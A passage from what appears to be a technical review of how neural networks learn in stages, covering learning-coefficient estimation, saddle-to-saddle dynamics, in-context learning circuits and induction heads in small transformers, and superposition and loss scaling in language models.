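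Watanabe's theorem about the estimator does not cover these runs either, because it assumes a bounded region, and the pull towards w* makes long excursions less likely but does not rule them out. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the same coefficient for a suitable choice of γ.

Deep linear networks also cannot test a sampler on every kind of minimum. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the coefficient. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two lines, so its codimension is 1, and half of that is ½. Near the line w₂ = 0, however, the loss rises only as the fourth power of w₂, which lowers the coefficient to ¼. In deep linear networks, which Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call "mildly singular", the coefficient always equals half the codimension, so a sampler could pass every test on them and still give the wrong coefficient for a minimum of this flatter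 kind.

Furman and Lau consider the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks an open question until someone derives exact coefficients to compare it with. Lau and colleagues therefore interpreted only relative values when they applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better test accuracy. They used the same sampler settings throughout each comparison, which removes one source of spurious differences but not a bias that depends on the geometry around each set of weights.

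Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried two of their samplers on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It had four layers made up only of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They estimated the coefficient of individual heads at many points during training, and showed the results for one head at four step sizes. With RMSProp, the curves were more consistent across step sizes and the loss had fewer spikes than with plain SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSProp returned no estimate, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

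This trial tested whether the estimates were stable, since there was no known coefficient to compare them with. Stable estimates can still be wrong, as they were at the generic points of the linear networks, where RMSProp's values varied little from run to run but were consistently too high. Estimates for an attention head could have the same problem, and no one would be able to tell.

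## Which nonlinear networks and small transformers learn in the same steps

A deep linear network learns in steps because its weights pass near saddles where it has fitted some modes but not others. A nonlinear network doesn't reduce to a single matrix, so it has no modes in this sense. A theory of its steps therefore needs another measure of what each step adds. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose counting units, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head.

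### How a wide network can act like a narrow one

In their framework, the output of a layer depends on a sum over its units,

Σ_i φ(x; u_i)v_i,

where u_i contains the incoming weights of unit i, φ is the function that the unit computes, and v_i contains its outgoing weights. Suppose a network with one unit is at a critical point, with a loss above zero because one unit cannot fit the data. A network with two units can compute the same function if both have the original incoming weights and they share the outgoing weights, say 70% and 30%. The gradients in the wider network are equal or proportional to those in the narrow one, so they are zero as well. Critical points of a narrow network therefore reappear in every wider one, and under mild conditions they are saddles there.

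Fukumizu and Amari discovered this construction in 2000, along with another in which the extra unit has zero weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham added two more. In a ReLU network, the extra unit's incoming weights can be a positive multiple of an existing unit's, and in a linear network they can be any combination of the existing units' incoming weights. During training, their networks visited saddles from these two new constructions and from the zero-weight one, but none from plain copies.

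There are also paths between these saddles. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if it outputs zero for every input, and two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. Each condition defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. On this set, the network can compute only what a narrower network could.

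Each step begins with the weights changing slowly near a saddle, where the network acts as if it had h units. A small deviation grows until it breaks one of the conditions, and the network starts to act as if it had h + 1 units. The weights then move quickly along the corresponding manifold and slow down again near the next saddle.

The theorems about saddles and manifolds hold for deep networks and any training data, but they show only that such a route exists. To find out whether training follows it, Zhang, Saxe and Latham analysed growth from small random weights in two-layer networks where φ is linear or quadratic in the incoming weights. They call this part of the argument heuristic.

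| Network | Unit | What a step adds | What separates the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Hidden neuron | One rank | Different mode strengths in the data |
| Linear, convolutional | Kernel | One kernel | Different mode strengths in the data |
| Quadratic | Hidden neuron | One neuron | Different starting weights |
| Linear attention | Head | One head | Different starting weights |
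| ReLU, fully connected | Hidden neuron | One kink | The growth analysis doesn't apply |

A kink is a place where the slope of the network's function changes abruptly. ReLU units with proportional weights produce kinks in the same place, so they count as one effective unit.

### Why one unit can outgrow the rest

In the linear case, the strongest mode grows fastest in all units at once, whereas in the quadratic case some units grow far ahead of others. The simplest version of the quadratic case is the equation dv/dt = v², in which a unit's relative growth rate increases with its size. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another starts 10% smaller, at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is still at 0.009. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

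The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations of linear networks and linear attention:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Hardly any effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Modes of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but still several |

Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more values. Starting with larger random weights also shortens the plateaus because the weights then pass farther from the saddles.

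The theory also predicts that when a linear network starts with large, low-rank weights, its loss will fall exponentially before reaching a plateau, because these weights put the network near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The simulations showed this pattern, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham believe nobody had observed before. This is good evidence for the theory, which otherwise mostly explains steps that researchers already knew about.

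The theory also implies that some networks should not learn this way. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights first develops rank-one weights, as a linear network does. But tanh(2z) is not a multiple of tanh(z), so hidden units with proportional weights can together compute more than a single unit could. The network therefore doesn't have to stop where a one-unit network would, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect that tanh networks generally lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Saxe and colleagues found that their tanh networks closely followed their sigmoid formula, but on a task that a linear map could solve exactly.

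### How long the first plateau lasts in a deep nonlinear network

Even if a tanh network skips the later saddles, it can stay for a long time near the first one, where all its weights are small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives how long it stays there as a function of the starting weights. The theory covers fully connected networks of any depth with a single output, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. The activation function must be smooth, equal zero at zero and have a positive slope there. Tanh meets these conditions, and so do GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, but ReLU does not.

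Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The escape time is then:

| Small layers r | Escape time proportional to | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | None |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | Adds a fixed amount |
| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | 100 times as long |

For larger r, the power of 1/ε is still r − 2. Deep linear networks follow the same law when every layer starts small, with the total number of layers in place of r. In nonlinear networks too, adding layers that start at ordinary size changes only the constant of proportionality.

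The reason is that a smooth activation function is almost linear while its inputs are small. The difficulty is to prove that the small departures from linearity don't accumulate over a long plateau. Gradient flow keeps the layers of a linear network balanced. Rawal and DeWeese showed that with an activation function σ, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring weight matrices drifts at a rate that depends on

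zσ′(z) − σ(z).

This expression is zero for a linear function. For tanh it is about −⅔z³. At z = 0.1, that is about −0.0007, while the activation is about 0.1. So the layers stay close enough to balance until the network escapes.

Γ in the table is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the correct output y times the input x. It measures how strongly the output correlates with the inputs, and you can calculate it from a data set before training. If the target contains several features, their contributions to E[yx] add as vectors and can partly cancel, which reduces Γ and delays learning.

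Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on networks with one to six small layers. For each r, they fitted the constant of proportionality at the smallest ε, then predicted the escape times at the other values. The predictions closely matched the measured times. They also fitted the constant on MNIST digits and used it to predict escape times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with targets that included the class labels. Predictions that used Γ to measure signal strength were off by 0.8% on average, while those using measures that ignored the angles between features were off by 38% to 49%. The predictions also remained accurate for training with finite steps and small batches. They were made before the test, but the theory predicts only how the escape time scales, so the constant has to be measured.

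The theorem requires starting weights that already give the output a positive correlation with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses this correlation, so at least half of ordinary random starts fail this requirement. Γ must also be above zero. If the target is the square of an input that is equally likely to be positive or negative, Γ is zero and the theory makes no prediction.

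The theory also does not produce a staircase. With a single output, E[yx] is one vector, however many features the target contains, so the network's correlations with all of them grow together. A deep linear network with a single output behaves the same way. Rawal and DeWeese expect that several outputs could bring back separate escapes, but they leave open both this question and what happens after the first escape.

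### What is missing from a proof for deeper networks

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies what happens near a later saddle, for networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. ReLU networks without biases have this property, so the results complement those for smooth activation functions.

Earlier work by the same researchers described the wait near zero. In a network where the power is L, weights that start at size δ stay small for a time proportional to 1/δ^(L−2), but usually settle into a particular direction. Many hidden neurons end up with almost no incoming or outgoing weight. These neurons remain inactive after the network escapes from near zero, until it reaches its next saddle.

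In the 2025 theorem, gradient flow starts near a saddle of this kind, where some neurons are active and others have zero weights. The flow stays nearby for a long time, while the inactive neurons' weights remain small and converge in direction. The proof separates the network's output into a part that depends on these weights and a part that does not, which is valid only near the saddle.

In experiments, the networks approached another saddle after the escape, again with some neurons at zero. Neurons that had been inactive before the escape stayed inactive until the networks approached this next saddle. Kumar and Haupt could not prove this behavior. Existing proofs of a complete sequence of saddles cover some linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear networks with special training data. Kumar and Haupt describe a proof for the whole of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

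The training algorithm Neuron Pursuit is based on the observed pattern. It starts with one neuron in each layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights and trains again. It worked in numerical experiments, which shows that growing a network this way can succeed but doesn't show that ordinary training learns in the same way.

### One drop or several in linear attention

The clearest calculations for attention concern in-context learning, in which a transformer adapts to examples in its input without changing its weights. For in-context linear regression, each input is a sequence of pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, followed by a new vector x_q. The hidden vector w changes from sequence to sequence, and the model has to predict w·x_q from the pairs. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) analyses this task for attention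 without the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive numbers that add up to one.

Let β be the average of yx over the pairs in the sequence. The part of the model that matters for this task computes

ŷ_q = Σ_i v_i βᵀM_i x_q,

where v_i is a number and M_i is the matrix with which head i compares the new vector to the examples. In practice, M_i is the product of two trained matrices, the key and the query. Theorists often merge them into one to simplify the mathematics, and this choice changes the number of steps.

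With merged weights, every entry of M_i can vary freely, so the prediction is linear in M_i. The model is therefore a two-layer linear network with a single output, whose inputs are the products of the entries of β and x_q. One head can represent any solution, so there is no saddle at which some heads are missing. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found only two fixed points and a single abrupt drop in the loss. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the drop as the escape from one manifold of fixed points, around small weights, to the other.

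When each head has a separate key vector k_i and query vector q_i, the matrix M_i = k_i q_iᵀ has rank one. If x has D dimensions, a complete solution requires D heads. The number of fixed points grows exponentially with D because the model can have learned any subset of the directions. The loss then falls in several steps.

A short calculation connects these steps to deep linear networks. Suppose that the sequences are long, the entries of w are independent with variance 1, and a head is aligned with a direction in which x has variance ν. If v_i, k_i and q_i all have size a, then while a is small,

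da/dt = ν²a².

A mode of strength ν² in a linear network with three weight matrices follows the same equation. Starting from a = 0.01, a head takes about 100 units of time to grow when ν is 1 and about 25 when ν is 2. Zhang, Singh and colleagues reduced the training dynamics to scalar equations, so their theory can predict the steps in this model from the data and the starting weights.

Changing the optimiser can remove the steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analysed the same kind of model under spectral gradient flow, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon. This flow changes a weight matrix at equal speed along all the singular directions of its gradient, and all the heads then learned at the same time. The derivation groups the key and query vectors of all heads into matrices, which alters the dynamics, but simulations without this simplification gave the same result. The loss still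 has the same saddles, but training no longer passes near them one by one.

Attention weights may also start learning later than the rest of the model. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention training as a series of approximations around successive saddles. In the first stage, two weight matrices other than the key and query matrices develop a rank-one structure, in a time proportional to ln(1/ε) for starting weights of size ε. The key and query matrices stay small throughout this stage because their gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero.

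### Three circuits in one small transformer

In *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), a transformer with softmax attention also starts out making predictions without using its context. The problem it is trained on resembles continuing "France, Paris, Spain, Madrid, Japan" by inferring that the answer is a capital. Each of three tasks assigns its own random labels to 64 classes of items. The model is given four items with their labels under one task and must predict the label of a fifth. The fifth item is not deliberately repeated among the examples, so the model can't in general solve the problem by copying.

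The transformer had two attention layers followed by a small ReLU classifier, and accuracy rose in three stages:

| Stage | What the model uses | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queried item only | The queried item | The queried item | 30–40% |
| 2 | The item and the labels in the context | Labels | The queried item | About 75% |
| 3 | The item and the item-label pairs | Each label's own item | Labels, now combined with their items | 100% |

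In the first stage, the model has learned the item's label under each task but cannot identify which task applies, so its accuracy is about one third. In the last stage, it can identify the task from the pairs. Minegishi and colleagues measured the share of attention in each pattern throughout training, and these shares changed abruptly when the accuracy did.

They also explained the height of the second plateau in a simpler version of the task, with two tasks, as many labels as classes, and no repeated items. The model has two candidate labels for the queried item. If one of them appears among the four labels in the context, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. With K classes this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model guesses, so its accuracy should be

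½ + 2/(K − 1).

This is 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Trained models matched these predictions closely, but the experimenters had restricted the models' attention to the pattern under study. The match therefore confirms what the second circuit does once it exists. The formula doesn't predict whether or when the circuit will form, or the 75% in the main experiment, which has three tasks and lets several classes share a label.

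The steps also don't correspond to increases in the number of units. In the basic experiment, the first layer's attention switches from the item to the labels and then to the pairs, while the number of heads stays the same. Nobody has shown that the weights are near critical points during the plateaus, so these changes don't yet count as dynamical transitions. An earlier workshop version, *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, called them phase transitions, but the later paper describes them as phases and abrupt changes.

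With several heads per layer, different heads could develop different circuits at the same time. Accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention measurements still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve can thus hide sudden changes inside a transformer, as a smooth loss curve can in a linear network.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

A transformer can also lose an ability it had earlier in training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a case that Panwar and colleagues had noticed earlier. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 noisy pairs, where x has eight dimensions. In each training run, the hidden vector w either came from a fixed list of M vectors, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, or was new every time.

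There are two natural ways to estimate w from the pairs. Ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while penalising large weights, works for any w and ignores the list. The specialised method compares the examples with every vector on the list and computes a weighted average, in which vector t_m has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − t_m·x)²/2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution when M is finite, but does poorly when w is not on the list. The methods differ most when the model has seen few examples. Before the first pair, ridge regression predicts zero, while the specialised method already uses the average of the list.

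For intermediate M, the transformers first came to behave like ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised method. Their loss on sequences with new vectors fell and later rose. To compare the runs, Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 sequences during training and projected them onto the two directions of greatest variation. The paths for intermediate M bent towards ridge regression on their way to the specialised method. These two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the projection leaves out most of it.

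The proposed explanation is the tradeoff between fit and complexity from the Bayesian theory. Ridge regression is simpler but fits the training data slightly worse, so the model should learn it first and later replace it with the more complex, specialised solution. The same tradeoff may explain why the length of the list, M, matters. As the list gets longer, the two methods make increasingly similar predictions, so specialising gains less and the switch should come later, possibly too late to happen during training. With a very short list, the specialised method fits far better and needs to store little, so learning ridge regression first has no advantage.

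Carroll and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficients of the competing solutions and report that the estimates support this account. This is a meaningful test, because finding that the specialised solution was simpler would have counted against the account. But nobody knows the true coefficients of these transformers, and the account assumes that training time plays a role similar to that of sample size. The account also came after the effect was discovered. It explains the order in which the two solutions appear but does not derive the training step at which one replaces the other.

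Other explanations rely on the speed or accuracy of particular mechanisms. For a related classification task, Nguyen and Reddy proposed that transformers acquire in-context learning faster than they memorise labels. Chan and colleagues suggested that in-context learning is more accurate for rare classes until the model has seen enough examples to memorise the answers. Carroll and colleagues regard their own account as higher-level and think it could apply to many tasks. It is compatible with either of the others, so evidence that the general solution is simpler would not show which mechanism makes it appear first.

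## What carries over to large language models

The transformers in the previous section solved artificial tasks whose best solutions theorists can write down. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of ordinary text, and nobody can list the critical points of its loss. Researchers have still looked in language models for learning in stages, superposition, and smooth loss curves that are sums of many steps. The most detailed studies of stages use a model with 3 million weights, while the measurements of superposition include models with up to 72 billion.

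### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in a language model involves induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. For example, a model that has read the name "Dursley" once, split into the tokens D, urs and ley, can complete it when D appears again.

Predicting B after the second A in the sequence A B … A takes two attention heads in different layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of B also carries information about A. In the second layer, the induction head attends from the second A to the position whose preceding token was also A, and copies B from there.

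The induction head searches for information that the previous-token head supplies, so it cannot work until that head exists. This resembles the two-weight network, where neither weight is useful without the other. The resemblance is only partial because a previous-token head probably also helps predict common token sequences, so developing it can reduce the loss before any induction head exists.

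### Five stages in a model with 3 million weights

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked a model of this kind throughout training. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, about 3 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of texts that includes computer code and legal documents.

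They divided training into stages without looking at what the model was learning. At many points during training, they estimated the local learning coefficient. They then smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. A stage is therefore a period in which the estimated complexity rises or falls, with a brief pause at either end. Finally, they searched for changes in the model that coincided with the stages:

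| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which tokens tend to follow the current one | Predictions came close to the actual frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens | Loss on such sequences fell, and removing information about position began to hurt |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads | Two first-layer heads attended more to the preceding token |
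| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads | Two second-layer heads attended to earlier matches, and predictions late in a text improved |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found | |

The model first used only the current token, then used more and more of the context. During LM2, the heads of the induction circuit also began to read from and write to the same directions, before their attention or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. Similarly, in deep linear networks with small starting weights, the directions settle before the loss changes.

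The stages are reasonably robust. When Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, and in three of the runs LM5 split into further stages. But all five runs used the same architecture and data, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other transformers go through the same stages. The exact boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a pause.

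These stages differ from the plateaus of the small models because the pauses are in the complexity curve, and the language model's loss does not clearly show the boundaries. Nobody has shown that the weights are near a critical point of the loss during a pause, so the stages do not yet count as dynamical transitions.

The complexity estimates should also be treated with caution. Their accuracy is uncertain outside linear networks, and Hoogland and colleagues ran the sampler at a much higher temperature than the theory prescribes. With batches of 100 examples, they set nβ to about 22, whereas the standard choice for a million examples would be about 72,000. A small nβ lets the weights move further, so the estimate reflects how the loss responds to moderate changes in the weights rather than to the vanishingly small changes that define the coefficient.

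### Where complexity fell

The estimated complexity fell in some stages, including LM3 in the language model. It also fell in a second model, a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned in-context linear regression with a new hidden vector for every sequence.

The regression model also had five stages. In LR1, it learned to predict zero, the best prediction that ignores the examples. In LR2, it learned to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs, and its estimated complexity dropped sharply. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signal before the output, went to zero. The model's output then depended on only a few directions in that signal, and changes to many other weights no longer affected it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this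 explains part of the drop in complexity. They found no significant change in LR5.

Theories of the small models do not explain these falls. A deep linear network gains rank with every mode it learns, and the standard Bayesian transition goes to a region with lower loss and higher complexity. Watanabe's formula allows a move to a simpler solution that fits equally well, but it does not explain why training would find the more complex solution first.

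LR3 and LR4 are a particular problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis because the loss and the estimated complexity both fell, which should rule out a matching switch in the posterior. Each stage would be a counterexample if the model were near a minimum at both ends of the stage and the estimates correctly ranked the complexity at those two points. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the middle of training are typically not at a minimum, so these stages may not refute the hypothesis. For the same reason, stages where complexity rises are weaker evidence for it.

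### The complexity of single attention heads

A single complexity estimate for the whole model cannot show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the complexity of each attention head separately in the same 3-million-weight language model. Their sampler changes one head's weights and holds all other weights fixed.

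The 16 complexity curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour at the end of training into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads, which memorise common groups of tokens that need not be adjacent. A standard clustering algorithm given only the curves produced the same groups. This agreement is good evidence that the curves contain information about what the heads do, because the two classifications used different measurements.

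In the second layer, the heads with the highest complexity had memorised the most multigrams, while induction heads and bracket-matching heads had lower complexity. This fits the idea that complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a head, since one short rule covers every case of induction but each multigram has to be stored separately.

Wang and colleagues repeated the complexity estimates with the loss measured on computer code. They expected higher values for induction heads, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and lower values for heads that store sequences from ordinary prose. The results matched both expectations. The two induction heads had almost the same complexity on the full data but clearly different values on code. Switching off the head with the higher value harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most.

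Wang and colleagues also measured the complexity on text that contains only simple multigrams, generated by a one-layer transformer. From about LM3 onwards, these values fell relative to those for the full data, which they interpret as a relative loss of information about simple multigrams. Some heads that had helped to predict simple multigrams later took on other roles. This suggests that total complexity may fall during LM3 because the model replaces many stored sequences with a shorter rule, but neither study establishes this.

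The head-level estimates are more convincing evidence than the total that separate developments occur within one run, but they don't show whether each head moves between critical points. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* uses a related method to examine a finished model instead of its training. In this paper, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how each head of the 3-million-weight model would respond to a slight change in the data. They imagine replacing a small fraction h of the training distribution with text of another kind, such as computer code. For each head they define a quantity φ, the increase in loss when the weights of that head alone move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h:

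χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance over weights sampled near the trained model. The second form makes the method practical because it requires only these samples, without retraining. Physicists similarly calculate a magnet's susceptibility from its fluctuations without an external field.

Baker and colleagues also split the susceptibility into contributions from individual tokens. After they subtract the average, a token has a negative value if changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make that token less likely. This means the head normally promotes the token, while a positive value means the head normally suppresses it. Some heads had positive values on repeated phrases, and Baker and colleagues interpret these heads as suppressing the continuation that an induction head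 would predict.

For each layer, principal component analysis split a table of the values for many tokens and all the heads into components. Each component pairs a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads, much as a mode in a linear network pairs an input pattern with an output pattern. The components separated induction heads from multigram heads, but the first component accounted for 95.3% of the variation in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The heads therefore share most of their response, and any finer distinctions come from a small remainder that sampling errors could easily affect.

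A physical system's susceptibility can become very large near a phase transition, but the study did not track susceptibilities across a transition in training. Its results support the claim that one can find parts of a language model from how they respond to data, but they are not evidence that these parts formed in steps.

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this method and several later ones, including one by Gordon and colleagues (2026), depend on the same kind of local sampling as the complexity estimates. They report that researchers have applied complexity estimates to language models of up to 100 million weights. That is over 30 times the size of the model in the studies above, but slightly smaller than OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's OPT family.

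### Measuring superposition in models of up to 72 billion weights

Measuring overlap between directions takes much less computation than sampling because it requires only a model's final weights. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used such measurements in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to ask whether superposition explains how language models' loss depends on their width m, the number of dimensions in the hidden layers.

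They first used the toy model to work out what to expect. The i-th most common feature was active with a probability proportional to i^(−α). They controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. Positive weight decay shrank the feature vectors, and the network then stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions. Negative weight decay pulled every vector towards length 1, so the network stored every feature.

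With little superposition, the loss comes from the rare features that the network has dropped. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, adding up the probabilities of the dropped features gives a loss proportional to m^(−(α−1)), where m is the network's width. Many other frequency distributions give no power law. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between many vectors in m dimensions is close to 1/m, so the loss should fall roughly as 1/m. Experiments on networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024 confirmed this, with fitted exponents of 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. For steeper power laws, Liu and colleagues found by experiment that the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1).

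They then examined four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. To map these models onto the toy model, they treated each token as a feature. A language model's final weight matrix has one row for each token, and the model scores a token by the overlap between that token's row and the hidden state. The vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the hidden states have at most several thousand dimensions. No row had a length close to zero, so the models represent all their tokens with overlapping vectors.

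The average squared overlap between normalised rows fell roughly as 1/m, though with so much scatter that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line. This confirms that the tokens are spread over many directions, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific, because random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 tokens, the smallest possible average is only 8% below the random value in 4,096 dimensions and less than 2% below it in 768. The scatter would hide differences this small, so the measurement cannot show whether training has arranged the tokens any better than chance.

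The test of the loss is more informative. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^κ + L₀.

The fit used the same constant C and exponent κ for all models, but a separate L₀ for each combination of model family and text. It gave κ = 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent calculated for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size and data, was 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1 but somewhat below it. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of the width-dependent loss instead of the predicted 50%.

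Token frequencies in these texts follow a power law with α close to 1. If tokens are the features, a toy model with little superposition would have a loss exponent near zero. The measured exponent is clearly not near zero, which makes the loss better evidence for superposition than the overlaps are.

But within a family, wider models also have more layers, which could lower the loss by themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that developers choose depth and width to keep their contributions to the loss in balance, so both contributions would appear to fall at a similar rate. They did not vary width at fixed depth to test this. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion weights, because developers who scaled models from 70 to 700 billion mostly added layers. Other theories also give a loss proportional to 1/m, for example by treating the units of a wide network as noisy copies whose errors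 average out, but Liu and colleagues consider these theories less relevant to language models.

None of this shows a phase transition. All the language models compared were in strong superposition, so the data do not include a crossing from weak to strong.

### Where text differs from the toy model's data

The basic toy model treats features as independent, but words are correlated. After "I like", both "cats" and "dogs" are plausible, so training pushes their rows closer together. Liu and colleagues allow for this in their calculation with a small positive average overlap that does not depend on width. But in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, correlations also changed which arrangement was best, so a language model need not contain the polygons and opposite pairs that independent features form.

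Treating tokens as features is a further simplification. A hidden state probably also represents grammar, topics and facts, and there may be millions of such features. This affects the predicted loss because, for independent features, Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls as 1/m only above a critical width of roughly E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E the number active at once. With 10 million features and 1,000 active, the critical width is about 9,200 dimensions, more than many language models have. With 100 active, it is about 1,150. Nobody knows n and E for a real model, so the formula cannot yet be used to predict which side of the transition the model should be on.

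The tasks also differ. The toy model reconstructs its input, and a wide enough network can do so perfectly. A language model has to spread probability over several possible continuations, and more width doesn't remove the uncertainty in the text, which is one reason the fit needs the constant L₀. Liu and colleagues show that, for small overlaps, the width-dependent part of the standard language-model loss is still proportional to the squared overlap. Their derivation assumes that the layers below have already produced the correct hidden state.

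In the toy model, positive weight decay weakens superposition. Developers routinely train language models with weight decay, yet these models still represent every token. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the loss function may be responsible, since it rewards a model for giving even an unimportant token a vector that points away from the others.

### How sharp steps add up to a smooth curve

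The total loss of a large model usually falls smoothly during training. Deep linear networks show how this can happen even if the model learns each part of its task abruptly. Suppose the modes have strengths s_k = k^(−a) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with a > ½ so that the total loss is finite.

In a network with two weight matrices, τ = 1 and a very small starting strength u₀, mode k rises at about

t = ln(1/u₀)/(2s_k) = ½ k^a ln(1/u₀).

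By time t, the network has therefore learned the modes up to an index K that grows in proportion to t^(1/a). The loss that remains is half the sum of the squared strengths of the other modes,

½ Σ_(k>K) k^(−2a) ≈ K^(1−2a)/(2(2a − 1)).

Substituting K gives

L ∝ t^(−(2a−1)/a).

For a = 1, the loss falls as 1/t, and for a = 2, it falls as t^(−1.5). With more weight matrices, each mode takes longer to learn, but the time is still proportional to 1/s_k, so the exponents stay the same.

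The next table shows how the steps disappear from view. It uses a = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001:

| Mode k | Half-rise | Length of rise (10% to 90%) | Gap before the next half-rise | Share of remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 13.1 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 39% |
| 10 | 57.6 | 22 | 5.2 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 461 | 220 | 4.1 | 1.0% |

The first two modes produce visible steps. About four modes rise at once around the tenth, and more than fifty do around the hundredth. Each of these fifty removes only 1% of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smooth. Between the tenth mode and the hundredth, the time grows 8-fold while the remaining loss falls about 10-fold, slightly steeper than 1/t. The logarithm in the half-rise formula causes the difference, since weaker modes start closer to their final strength.

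Michaud and colleagues' 2023 quantization model applies similar reasoning to language models. As Liu and colleagues describe it, it assumes that a network learns discrete features or skills whose importance follows a power law. Suppose the k-th skill matters in a fraction of predictions proportional to k^(−c), with c above 1, and each missing skill adds the same amount to the loss whenever it matters. A network with the first K skills then has a remaining loss proportional to K^(−(c−1)). If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it matters, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−(c−1)/c).

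The skill model's exponent differs from the linear network's because the two losses scale differently. In the linear network, a mode's waiting time is inversely proportional to its strength, and its contribution to the loss is proportional to the square of its strength. In the skill model, a skill's waiting time is inversely proportional to its frequency, and its contribution to the loss is proportional to its frequency. The loss therefore falls as t^(−1.5) in a linear network with a = 2, but as t^(−0.5) in the skill model with c = 2. The linear network's steps follow from the equations of training, while the skill model assumes discrete skills, so a power law that fits the skill model's formula cannot by itself show that the skills are discrete.

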